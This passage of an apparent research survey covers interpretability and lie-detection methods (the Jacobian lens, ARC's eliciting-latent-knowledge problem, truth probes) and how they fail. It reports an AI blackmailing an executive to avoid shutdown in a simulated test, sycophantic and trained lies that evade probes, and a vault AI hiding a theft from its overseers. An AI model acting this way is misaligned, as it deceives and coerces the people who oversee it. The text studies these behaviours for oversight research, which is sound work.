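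The warm start makes large shifts of this kind less likely, since both parts begin with the usual meanings of words. In the "penalty" experiment, one word also had roughly the effect you would expect from its meaning. For coercion, builders still have to check against their reference cases whether the word appears for patients under threat but not for patients who are merely upset.

An autoencoder can also score well overall while losing a concept that matters. In the numerical example, activations had an average squared distance of 0.5 from the mean. If coercion accounts for 0.01 of that, an autoencoder that omits it completely loses only 0.02 from its score, so it could still explain 0.7 of the variance without ever distinguishing a coerced patient from anyone else.

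Because the verbaliser is a full language model, it may also add conclusions of its own. An activation that represents an anxious employee and a signed form might lead it to write about coercion even if the original model never made that connection. A linear probe has much less capacity to do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that there may also be information a model cannot put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour that other methods can detect.

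### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published a simpler method that doesn't involve a second language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which scores each word in a model's vocabulary by how strongly an activation disposes the model to produce that word, now or later in the text.

A small change to an activation at layer ℓ and token t passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations at that token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these effects, showing how much each number in the final activation changes per unit of change in each earlier number. Gurnee and colleagues average the tables over many pairs of tokens in 1,000 ordinary prompts:

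J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Averaging removes effects specific to one context. For example, representing a spider makes "eight" more likely when the question is about legs, but not in most contexts. The effect on the word "spider" itself should be more general, and so remain after averaging.

To read a new activation h at layer ℓ, researchers calculate

scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

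Here norm adjusts the scale, W_U is the model's own table for turning a final activation into a score for every token, and softmax converts these scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives a ranked list of words.

For example, suppose "threat" depends only on the first number of the final activation and "form" only on the second, and a middle-layer activation is (1, 3). If the later layers swap the two numbers, J_ℓ turns it into (3, 1), and "threat" ranks first. An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to (1, 3) and would rank "form" first. It assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates, an assumption that is less accurate in earlier layers.

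In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Meaningful words appear in the middle layers, and the last few layers mainly show the next token. When Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers.

In *J-Space*, David Louapre (2026) tried the lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open Google model with 34 layers, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The lens's top word was "spiders" in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only from about layer 26. This result comes from one prompt, and Louapre didn't test whether the model used the representation, but it shows that people outside Anthropic can apply the method.

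### Swapping one concept for another

Each word's row of W_U J_ℓ gives a direction, so researchers can measure how strongly an activation expresses two words and swap the two amounts without changing the rest of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" in the model's activations, its answer changed from 8 to 6.

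They repeated this with 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate fact. Swapping that fact for another produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the fact took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the fact to compute the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8".

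A representation that carries a concept should also work in more than one task. After a swap from "France" to "China", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the swap's strength raised the number of successes to 101. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

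Gurnee and colleagues also tested how much of a concept's effect these word directions carry. They define the J-space as all the activations that can result from adding together a few word directions, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts. They took representations of concepts that they had found without the lens, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for 6–7% of the variance when the model had to name something it had chosen, and 10–15% when it had to use an intermediate fact. The swaps gave these results:

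| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five outputs | New fact determines the model's top answer |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the representation | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Most of the effect therefore comes from a small share of the variance. This makes the worry about reconstruction scores more serious, because a natural language autoencoder could explain most of an activation's variance and still miss the part that determines the answer.

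### When the word on the list doesn't matter

The model doesn't use the J-space for everything. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 Spanish passages and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" was on the word list in all of these tasks, so a word's presence there doesn't show that the model's current behaviour depends on it.

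The lists can also omit information that the model uses. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking their length, but numbers appeared on the lists only when the researchers asked for the length directly. Similarly, an AI might write more gently to a patient under pressure without "pressure" or "threat" appearing on any list.

The researchers then suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten strongest word directions at each token across a range of middle layers, except those for words the model was about to write. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions that needed an intermediate fact fell almost to zero. Performance on translation, summarisation and writing sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance hardly declined on multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and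 finding an answer in a passage. The model also did better on mathematics problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

An AI might sort patients' records by whether the patient was coerced without using the J-space, if it can do this as a simple classification. It would be more likely to need the J-space to work out that a patient's agreement is invalid because her employer threatened her. A builder's findings from using the lens to study the second task may not apply to the first.

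### The limits of a vocabulary

The basic lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can't list a concept that takes several tokens, as "informed consent" usually does. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer words and phrases. Builders could also look for related words such as "agree", "risk" and "signed", but those might all appear even when the patient didn't understand the form.

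Louapre points out that words with several meanings also cause trouble. In a hospital record, "pressure" could mean pressure from the patient's employer or her blood pressure. Swapping the word for another and asking a range of questions can help tell these meanings apart. The direction probably concerns the employer if the AI starts describing the patient's agreement as freely given, and blood pressure if the AI changes its recommendation about her heart medicine.

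The model's vocabulary also limits what the lens can find. Neel Nanda and two colleagues applied it to Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary has single tokens for several Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does this mean". These tokens appeared when the model read ambiguous text such as crossword clues and lines of poetry. Steering against them made the model less likely to recognise puns and wordplay, though the researchers hand-picked the prompts and call the result preliminary. Nanda suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have similar representations that a lens limited to single tokens can't show. Some concepts may have no word in any language, and finding them would require other methods.

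### Independent tests and criticism

Nanda published these results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of reviews that Anthropic invited. He considers the evidence compelling that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and thinks the lens gives a useful approximation of it. He also reports replicating the core claims on Qwen, but the individual results were mixed:

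| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated, both for reading and for swapping |
| Recognising a misspelt word | Replicated |
| Changing what the model reports thinking of | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Questions with an unstated intermediate fact | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate fact |
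| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

The result for unstated facts matters most because it does not rule out a simpler explanation. The directions for "France" and "Paris" may share a general "French" component. Swapping "France" for another country could then change the capital directly, without the model using the country as a step in its reasoning. Nanda thinks the questions were too easy, and that the failures with rhymes and arithmetic may come from mistakes in the replication or from Qwen being a weaker model. These suggestions are reasonable but untested, so for now the evidence that the lens finds successive steps of reasoning comes mostly from Claude.

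Nanda also questions one of Anthropic's safety experiments. In a simulated scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The researchers suppressed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words. The share of responses in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test had helped prevent blackmail. But suppressing "fake" also makes the model less likely to write the word, and what it writes affects what it does next. Nanda expects some real effect from silent recognition, but the experiment doesn't separate it from the effect of written reasoning.

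He would use the lens mainly to suggest hypotheses, and expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms. But trying it takes little compute. A lens made from ten prompts worked almost as well as one made from 1,000, whereas the reinforcement learning for a natural language autoencoder on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

Using both methods gives some protection against the errors of either. When the methods agreed about whether a model had recognised a test, Nanda counted this as partial support for each, but noted that both depend on how the model represents words. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent methods.

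For consent, the builders could run both methods on some of their coerced cases without looking for any particular concept. If "boss", "fired" and "afraid" keep appearing, the builders can treat them as candidates for new probes and collect matched pairs to test each one. They should also examine the coerced cases where no relevant word appears. If a probe still distinguishes those cases from the near misses, the model contains information about coercion that neither method put into words.

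## Telling what the AI believes from what a person would believe

If the people labelling the reference cases can be fooled, a reader trained on their labels may learn to predict what they would say instead of reporting what the AI represents. Its score on the reference cases won't show whether this has happened.

### A diamond in a vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains it with the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI operates the machinery. For any sequence of actions, it predicts what the vault's camera will show, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video people would approve of.

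Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a robber take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still on its pedestal. The video looks perfect, but the AI could hardly have predicted it without representing the screen, so the information people need is somewhere inside the AI.

The builders therefore add a reader, which ARC calls a reporter. It draws on the AI's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", and it learns from people's answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two readers that this training could produce:

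- The **direct translator** works out the answer from the AI's own variables. The AI might represent what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the points that contain the diamond and reports which of these descriptions fits.
- The **human simulator** takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

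When the screen is in place, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

ARC counts only clear failures, in which the question is about something concrete, the answer is plainly wrong, and the AI correctly predicts the consequences of the event that its reader denies. When ARC announced the report, it said the core difficulty was the mapping between the AI's model of the world and a person's. This is close to the pointers problem, with the added question of which mapping will result from training.

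### Why training can favour the simulator

Suppose people judge 1,000 cases correctly. The translator and the simulator both match all 1,000 labels, so training favours neither. If we add 20 cases in which people wrongly answer that the diamond is there because a screen has faked the camera's view, the simulator matches 1,020 labels and the translator still matches 1,000, so training favours the simulator. More data of the same kind makes this worse, since ten times as many cases would put the simulator ahead by 200.

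If the builders could find the 20 mistakes, they could remove them, which would restore the tie. Correcting them is better because it puts the translator ahead. If a guard opens the vault in 15 of those cases and finds it empty, the builders can change those labels to "no". The translator then matches 1,015 labels and the simulator 1,005. But correcting labels only helps with deceptions that somebody eventually discovers.

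The same thing can happen with consent. Suppose an employer coaches a patient to sound willing, and the staff who read her record label her agreement as free. The AI may have inferred from her earlier messages that she is afraid. Training a probe on the staff's labels would penalize it for reflecting that fear and reward it for predicting the staff's mistake.

### Collecting better labels

Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would work whatever the AI was like inside. They proposed one method after another and rejected each as soon as they could describe a plausible AI on which it might fail. This standard is strict, so a counterexample doesn't show that a method would usually fail.

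The simplest method trains the reader on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people understand everything that happens. The builders hope the reader will stay honest when a stronger AI takes over. It might, since translating what the AI already knows seems a natural way to answer. The counterexample is the tie at 1,000, because the simulator also answers every easy case correctly. It goes wrong only when the stronger AI does something people can't see.

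A trusted person could break the tie by tampering with the vault and labeling the result herself. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person might think of. She exploits number 9, while someone watching the video considers numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reader that imitates this observer gets the case wrong, but training could instead produce a reader that imitates someone who checks all 100 weaknesses. That reader would do as well as the translator until the AI used an attack outside human knowledge, such as one that uses a little-known property of transistors to corrupt the camera's memory.

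AI assistants could teach people about such attacks. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network may be a much more efficient way to gain knowledge than explaining it to people. In that case, the reader can imitate the best-informed person the builders have the resources to teach. They also consider letting people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, even one they would never have discovered. That model may have no variable for a diamond, and people who used it could then label only the video.

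### Penalising the simulator

Another approach keeps the same labels and penalises some property that the simulator has and the translator lacks.

An obvious approach is to penalise complexity, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the translator only needs to define a few human concepts in the AI's terms. If the simulator takes 10,000 lines of code and the translator 2,000, the penalty favours the translator. But the translator gets longer as the AI's model becomes more sophisticated. If the AI reasons about fields instead of solid objects, translation might take 30,000 lines, and the penalty would favour the simulator, whose length hasn't changed.

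A penalty on computing time has a better chance, because the translator can reuse work that the AI has already done. It fails if the training cases are easy enough for the simulator to solve with little computation. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever choice of cases could prevent this.

Builders could also reward the reader for using early steps of the AI's computation. The AI may work out that the robber takes the diamond long before it works out how the whole video will look, which the simulator needs. This can fail if a very competent robber blocks the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. The AI can then work out that people will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether it is, so a reader that answers as early as possible may report what people will believe.

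Consistency requirements compare a reader's answers across cases. Suppose two plans are nearly identical, but the screen tears in one and stays intact in the other. A reader that reports tampering only when the screen tears is probably reporting what people can see. The counterexample is a reader that predicts which checks people will apply and gives answers that pass them. Christiano and colleagues don't consider this counterexample conclusive, because keeping false answers consistent across many cases might take more computation than answering truthfully.

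In 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that some solution works even in the worst case. No one had shown that any of these penalties guarantees an honest reader, but several narrowed the conditions under which training produces the simulator instead.

### What a complete solution would imply

Suppose someone found an automatic method that takes a good predictor and a set of cases people can label, and returns a reader with two guarantees. The reader never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the labelled set. The builders could add that case to the labelled set and run the method again. Each round would add at least one case, so the process would end only when the reader answered "yes" in every case where that is the correct answer.

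This seems too much to get from 1,000 simple labels. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks normal, but the dog starves because its body can't use any food on Earth. A reader would have to treat the mirror image as a problem when asked whether the dog is healthy, but treat a mirror-image diamond as the same diamond when asked whether it is still in the vault. The difference depends on what people value in dogs and diamonds, but the labels contained only answers to factual questions. So either values can somehow be recovered from such answers, or no method can provide both guarantees for every case.

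This is a puzzle, not a proof, because nobody has derived a contradiction from the two guarantees. The puzzle also depends on including cases where the question has no settled meaning. If the reader may answer "unclear", the process can stop at a smaller set of cases, and an AI that plans can stay within that set. The diamond behind the screen is a clear case even though people can't see it, and the argument gives no reason to think such cases are out of reach.

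### Early experiments: 2022 and 2023

If human labels are the problem, one response is to do without them. In December 2022, Collin Burns and three colleagues published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, which uses only the logical relation between a statement and its negation. For each question, they gave a language model one version answered "yes" and one answered "no", and trained a probe to give each version a probability of being true. With p₊ for the "yes" version and p₋ for the "no" version, training minimises

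(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Across six models and ten datasets, the probe was on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when a prompt led a model to answer wrongly.

The weakness of this formula is that things other than truth also fit it. A probe has zero loss if it gives one version of each question 1 and the other 0, whichever version gets the 1. For 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to do this, and only one is correct for every question.

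In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that this matters in practice by randomly adding "banana" or "shed" to the end of film reviews. The method often learned to tell the two words apart instead of telling positive reviews from negative ones. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it could learn what Alice thought. The method finds the most prominent yes-or-no feature, which may be somebody's opinion, so removing the labels doesn't rule out the human simulator.

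Alex Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI took another approach in 2023. They trained models to make systematic mistakes when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. This gave the researchers cases in which a model answered wrongly but probably still had the right answer. Probes trained on prompts without Bob usually found the right answer on prompts with Bob, especially in the middle layers. In a later version of the paper, the best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the two kinds of prompt, and 75% on questions harder than those it had learned from, which is evidence that probes can generalise from easy questions to hard ones. But the models learned their mistakes in a short extra round of training, which may leave the original knowledge unusually easy to find.

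### Do truth probes carry over to new statements?

Most later work trains a probe on statements that people know to be true or false, then tests it on something different. The smallest change is adding the word "not". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple positive facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. Probes from the middle layers did well on both. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation.

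A probe for lies can succeed on new subjects without detecting lying itself. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe for lies about history that scored a perfect 1.000 on lies about geography and science. But every lie followed a request to play a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short direct question, so the probe may have detected only the request.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried a wider range of truths on Llama 3.3 70B. They used definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and statements about ethical behaviour. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others. They failed almost completely on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55:

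- In **sycophantic lies**, the model first answered a science question on its own, then switched to a different answer after a user claimed to be an expert and said which answer they believed.
- In the **reversed-expectation** cases, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected.

The sycophantic cases resemble the vault because the user's belief differs from what the model would otherwise have said. Further training as a chat assistant seems to make sycophantic lies harder for probes to detect. Probes trained on other kinds of truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on these lies in the original 70B model but 0.62 in the chat version.

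A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions at many levels of generality, from ones that work everywhere to ones that work for a single kind of statement. But they found the general direction using labelled examples of every kind of lie, and a builder can't label examples of a kind of lie nobody has thought of. In a smaller Llama model, moving activations along the general direction slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while moving them along most of the narrow directions strengthened it. A direction that detects truth everywhere may therefore play little part in producing the model's answers.

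### Probes that follow the instructions

A truth probe might fail because it learned something that only correlated with truth in its training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this using characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. They ran existing probes on 8,916 answers collected from three models, half given as an ordinary assistant and half in character.

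At first each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. Most probes did well, but recognising the prompt would have been enough for a perfect score. The researchers then placed both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt. In a further test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction, such as to use square brackets, and the false answer obeyed it. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

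| What the probe was trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | True answer breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts stated after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
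| True and false facts stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The researchers' own mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score of 0.032 means the probe almost always ranked a false answer that followed instructions above a true answer that didn't. Several of these probes seem to have learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. This is easy to confuse with truth in ordinary training data, because models learn to follow instructions and to be honest at the same time.

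The researchers' own probe adds training questions on which the prompt tells the model to answer wrongly. It is trained on both the wrong answers that follow the prompt and the right answers that don't, so obedience no longer predicts truth. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising because the training data covered that kind of test, but the 0.976 came from characters that weren't in the training data. Other confusions probably remain. On Google's Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect in all three of the researchers' tests for known confusions but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

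von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly, on matters where the right answer is well established. Their result shows that a probe can separate truth from what a flat-earther would say. It can't show whether the probe would separate truth from what a well-informed person would say, because on these questions the two are the same. A human simulator could have scored 0.976 too.

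### Models trained to lie

All of those models gave false answers because a prompt led them to. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examines models that learned during training to hide something. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Training may instead have changed its belief or taught it to give that answer automatically. The paper surveys seven families of such models and finds little evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

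They therefore trained 13 models that mention their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning but deny them in their answers. One kind believes that its user is a woman. When translating into French a sentence about going to the bakery, it uses feminine word endings for the speaker. But when asked directly, it says it has no information about the user's gender.

Detectors that worked on prompted lies did much worse on these models. The median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, fell as follows:

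| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The method in the last row comes from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), which reported that it also caught lies by models trained to lie. Guessing would score 0.50. Part of the fall comes from where the threshold was set. The probe in the first row still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, so it ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold missed most of the lies.

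Another language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but its task was much easier because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues point out that this circularity is hard to avoid. Researchers can't confirm that a model is lying without some way of detecting what it believes, so they can test detectors only on lies that somebody can already detect in some setting, and not on the undetectable lies that ARC's problem concerns.

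In tests on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. It is unknown whether the same is true of trained lies. Individual results also need checking. An earlier paper reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms, but Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in the code that set the probe's threshold. When they corrected it, the figure fell to 73.2%.

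A single probe may not detect every kind of deception well. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a general probe raised the AUC by only 0.032, compared with 0.108 when they matched the probe to the type of deception. They chose the matches after seeing the results, so the higher figure is a best case. It is most relevant to a hospital that already knows which kind of deception it fears, such as an AI hiding a medication error.

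### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Builders could model people's mistakes instead of trying to keep them out of the labels. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an old experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes hovered between the ball and the camera, and people watching the video credited it with grasping the ball. If the builders know that these viewers believed they saw a grasp, the builders can conclude that people value grasping, and can stop rewarding the hovering.

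Lang and Forré describe each event by how strongly it has certain features. Let λ be the list of its true feature strengths, ε the strengths that a person believes it has, and R the value that the person gives to each feature. Then

true value = λ · R

person's score = ε · R

Builders who know what people believed can work out R from the scores and then apply it to what really happened.

Suppose the features are "the diamond is in the room" and "something blocks the camera". A person scores an ordinary day at 10 and an obvious theft behind a blocked camera at −5. She also gives 10 to a theft hidden by a convincing screen, because she mistakes it for an ordinary day. A learner that links her scores to the true features averages the −5 and the 10 for the two thefts, and values blocking the camera at 2.5. A learner that models her beliefs treats the second 10 as a score for an ordinary day,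 so it infers R = (10, −5) and values the hidden theft at −5.

This works only if people's beliefs are varied enough. Unless the builders know something else about R, every combination of features that can really occur must be a weighted sum of combinations that people believed they saw. Lang and Forré call such a belief model complete. In the example, the belief model wouldn't be complete without the obvious theft, because the person would never have believed that anything blocked the camera, so her scores would fit any value for that feature. In their similar example with computer code, if reviewers never notice a security flaw, their scores are compatible with liking security flaws. Adding one program whose flaw they do notice fixes this, even if they still miss the flaw in another program.

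The method also assumes that value is a weighted sum of features and that the builders know both lists, λ and ε. Nobody has a full list of the features people care about, so Lang and Forré relax this assumption. The builders can use a stand-in model with different features, provided it can reproduce every combination of true values and scores that the person's own model allows. If the stand-in is also complete, it leads to the right values. The stand-in meets the first condition if the person's features are linear functions of its features, in a way that also fits the person's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest building the stand-in from a large pretrained model, since work on sparse autoencoders gives some reason to expect human concepts to be linear in its activations. This proposal is preliminary, and they haven't tested it.

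In ARC's terms, ε is the output of a human simulator, which is useful here as long as nobody mistakes it for the truth. But λ still has to record that the screen was there, and for a new plan that information may exist only inside the AI. If the AI's activations represent the screen, the weights R can take it into account. If the features leave the screen out, even a perfect model of people's mistakes won't reveal the theft. The proposal therefore reduces the harm from bad labels, but builders still need something close to a direct translator.

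When builders collect labels about consent, they should record what each staff member saw, what the staff member believed about the patient's understanding and any pressure on the patient, and whether the staff member judged the consent valid. If the builders later learn that an employer coached the patient, they can correct the facts of the case and still learn from the judgement. They also need some cases in which staff noticed pressure, because otherwise they can't tell from the labels how much pressure matters to the staff.

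## Working with concepts that people do not have

An AI may sort cases by something that staff couldn't label correctly even if they had every fact. Suppose builders find a direction in a hospital AI's activations that is high for some patients who agree to an operation. It predicts which of them will withdraw their agreement within a week, and the builders' probes for threats, fear and understanding don't account for it. They call it "florn", because a familiar word would suggest that they already know what it is.

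### Learning, approximating or only using a concept

The builders might show doctors thirty patients who are florn and thirty who aren't. If the doctors can then sort new patients the way the AI does, they have learned the concept, whether or not they can put it into words. They may instead find only an approximation, such as "agreed quickly after a long silence", which covers most of the same patients. The builders then need to know which patients the approximation gets wrong.

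The doctors might also do no better than chance, however many examples they see. They can still use the concept by asking the AI which patients are florn and checking whether those patients withdraw. People are in roughly this position with move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players, and AlphaGo won the game, but Hewitt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody yet understood the general idea behind it.

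Whether people can learn a concept also depends on the learner. Hewitt and colleagues borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who studied what learners can do with help but not alone. A new word is useful for a concept in that range. If the concept is beyond it, people can name the concept but still won't understand it.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that a more capable AI would probably keep human concepts for things people perceive, such as dogs and tables, because there may be no better features for identifying them than the ones people use. New concepts are more likely in fundamental physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own. According to the essay, an AI would probably also invent concepts for particular purposes, as people invented "pawn" for chess. Florn could be a concept of this kind. These predictions rest on arguments, not measurements,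 and people still disagree about how alien AI concepts will be.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn an AI's concepts comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted from its activations. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could read human concepts from the early layers of another strong chess network with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50–65%. They see this as a drift towards alien representations, though the deeper layers might also hold familiar ideas in a different format, as Othello-GPT did with "mine" and "yours".

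In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, which gives it an expected score of about 61% against the weaker one. Concepts that separate the two versions are likely to be ones AlphaZero learned late.

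Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared the line it chose with lines it rated lower, and looked for a direction v that was higher throughout the chosen line:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the chosen line and of a weaker one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it tends to set most of them to zero. An all-zero v would satisfy the condition as written, so a useful calculation must also require some gap between the two sides.

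Suppose each set of activations has two numbers, and the chosen line's activations exceed the weaker line's by (2, 1) after one move and by (2, −1) after the next. If the required gap is 1, the solution is v = (0.5, 0), because only the first number is higher both times. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also compared each chosen line with several weaker ones that branched off at different moves, so v was less likely to reflect an accident of one comparison.

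### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Most of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. One tested whether a concept could be taught. They collected positions in which the concept's direction was higher throughout AlphaZero's preferred line, and chose as the "student" an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

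Students learned much more from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. But they also improved more on random positions, so some of what they learned was probably general chess skill rather than the particular concept.

To test whether a concept was new, the researchers tried to rebuild its direction from k basic directions found in human games, and then from k found in AlphaZero's games:

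novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if its novelty score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. Together, the two filters kept about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates. The novelty score depends on what people have played, so it could count an idea as new if grandmasters know it but rarely use it.

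### What four grandmasters learned

The human students were four grandmasters who all held or had held world championship titles. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
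|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One puzzle illustrates AlphaZero's ideas. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later. Without the pawn's advance, the sacrifice would have lost. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but this use of it was new to the grandmaster. His score on puzzles about this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

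Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The grandmaster may have learned to use the concept without anyone being able to define it.

Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. But with eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. The evidence therefore favours a real improvement, but not overwhelmingly.

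The grandmasters may also have improved for reasons other than learning the concepts. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have taught them to look for strange moves in general, a possibility Schut and colleagues raise, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. The puzzles were split at random between the tests before and after the lesson, so the later ones may have been easier. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so we can't tell from the results whether a concept that one of them learned could be taught to another.

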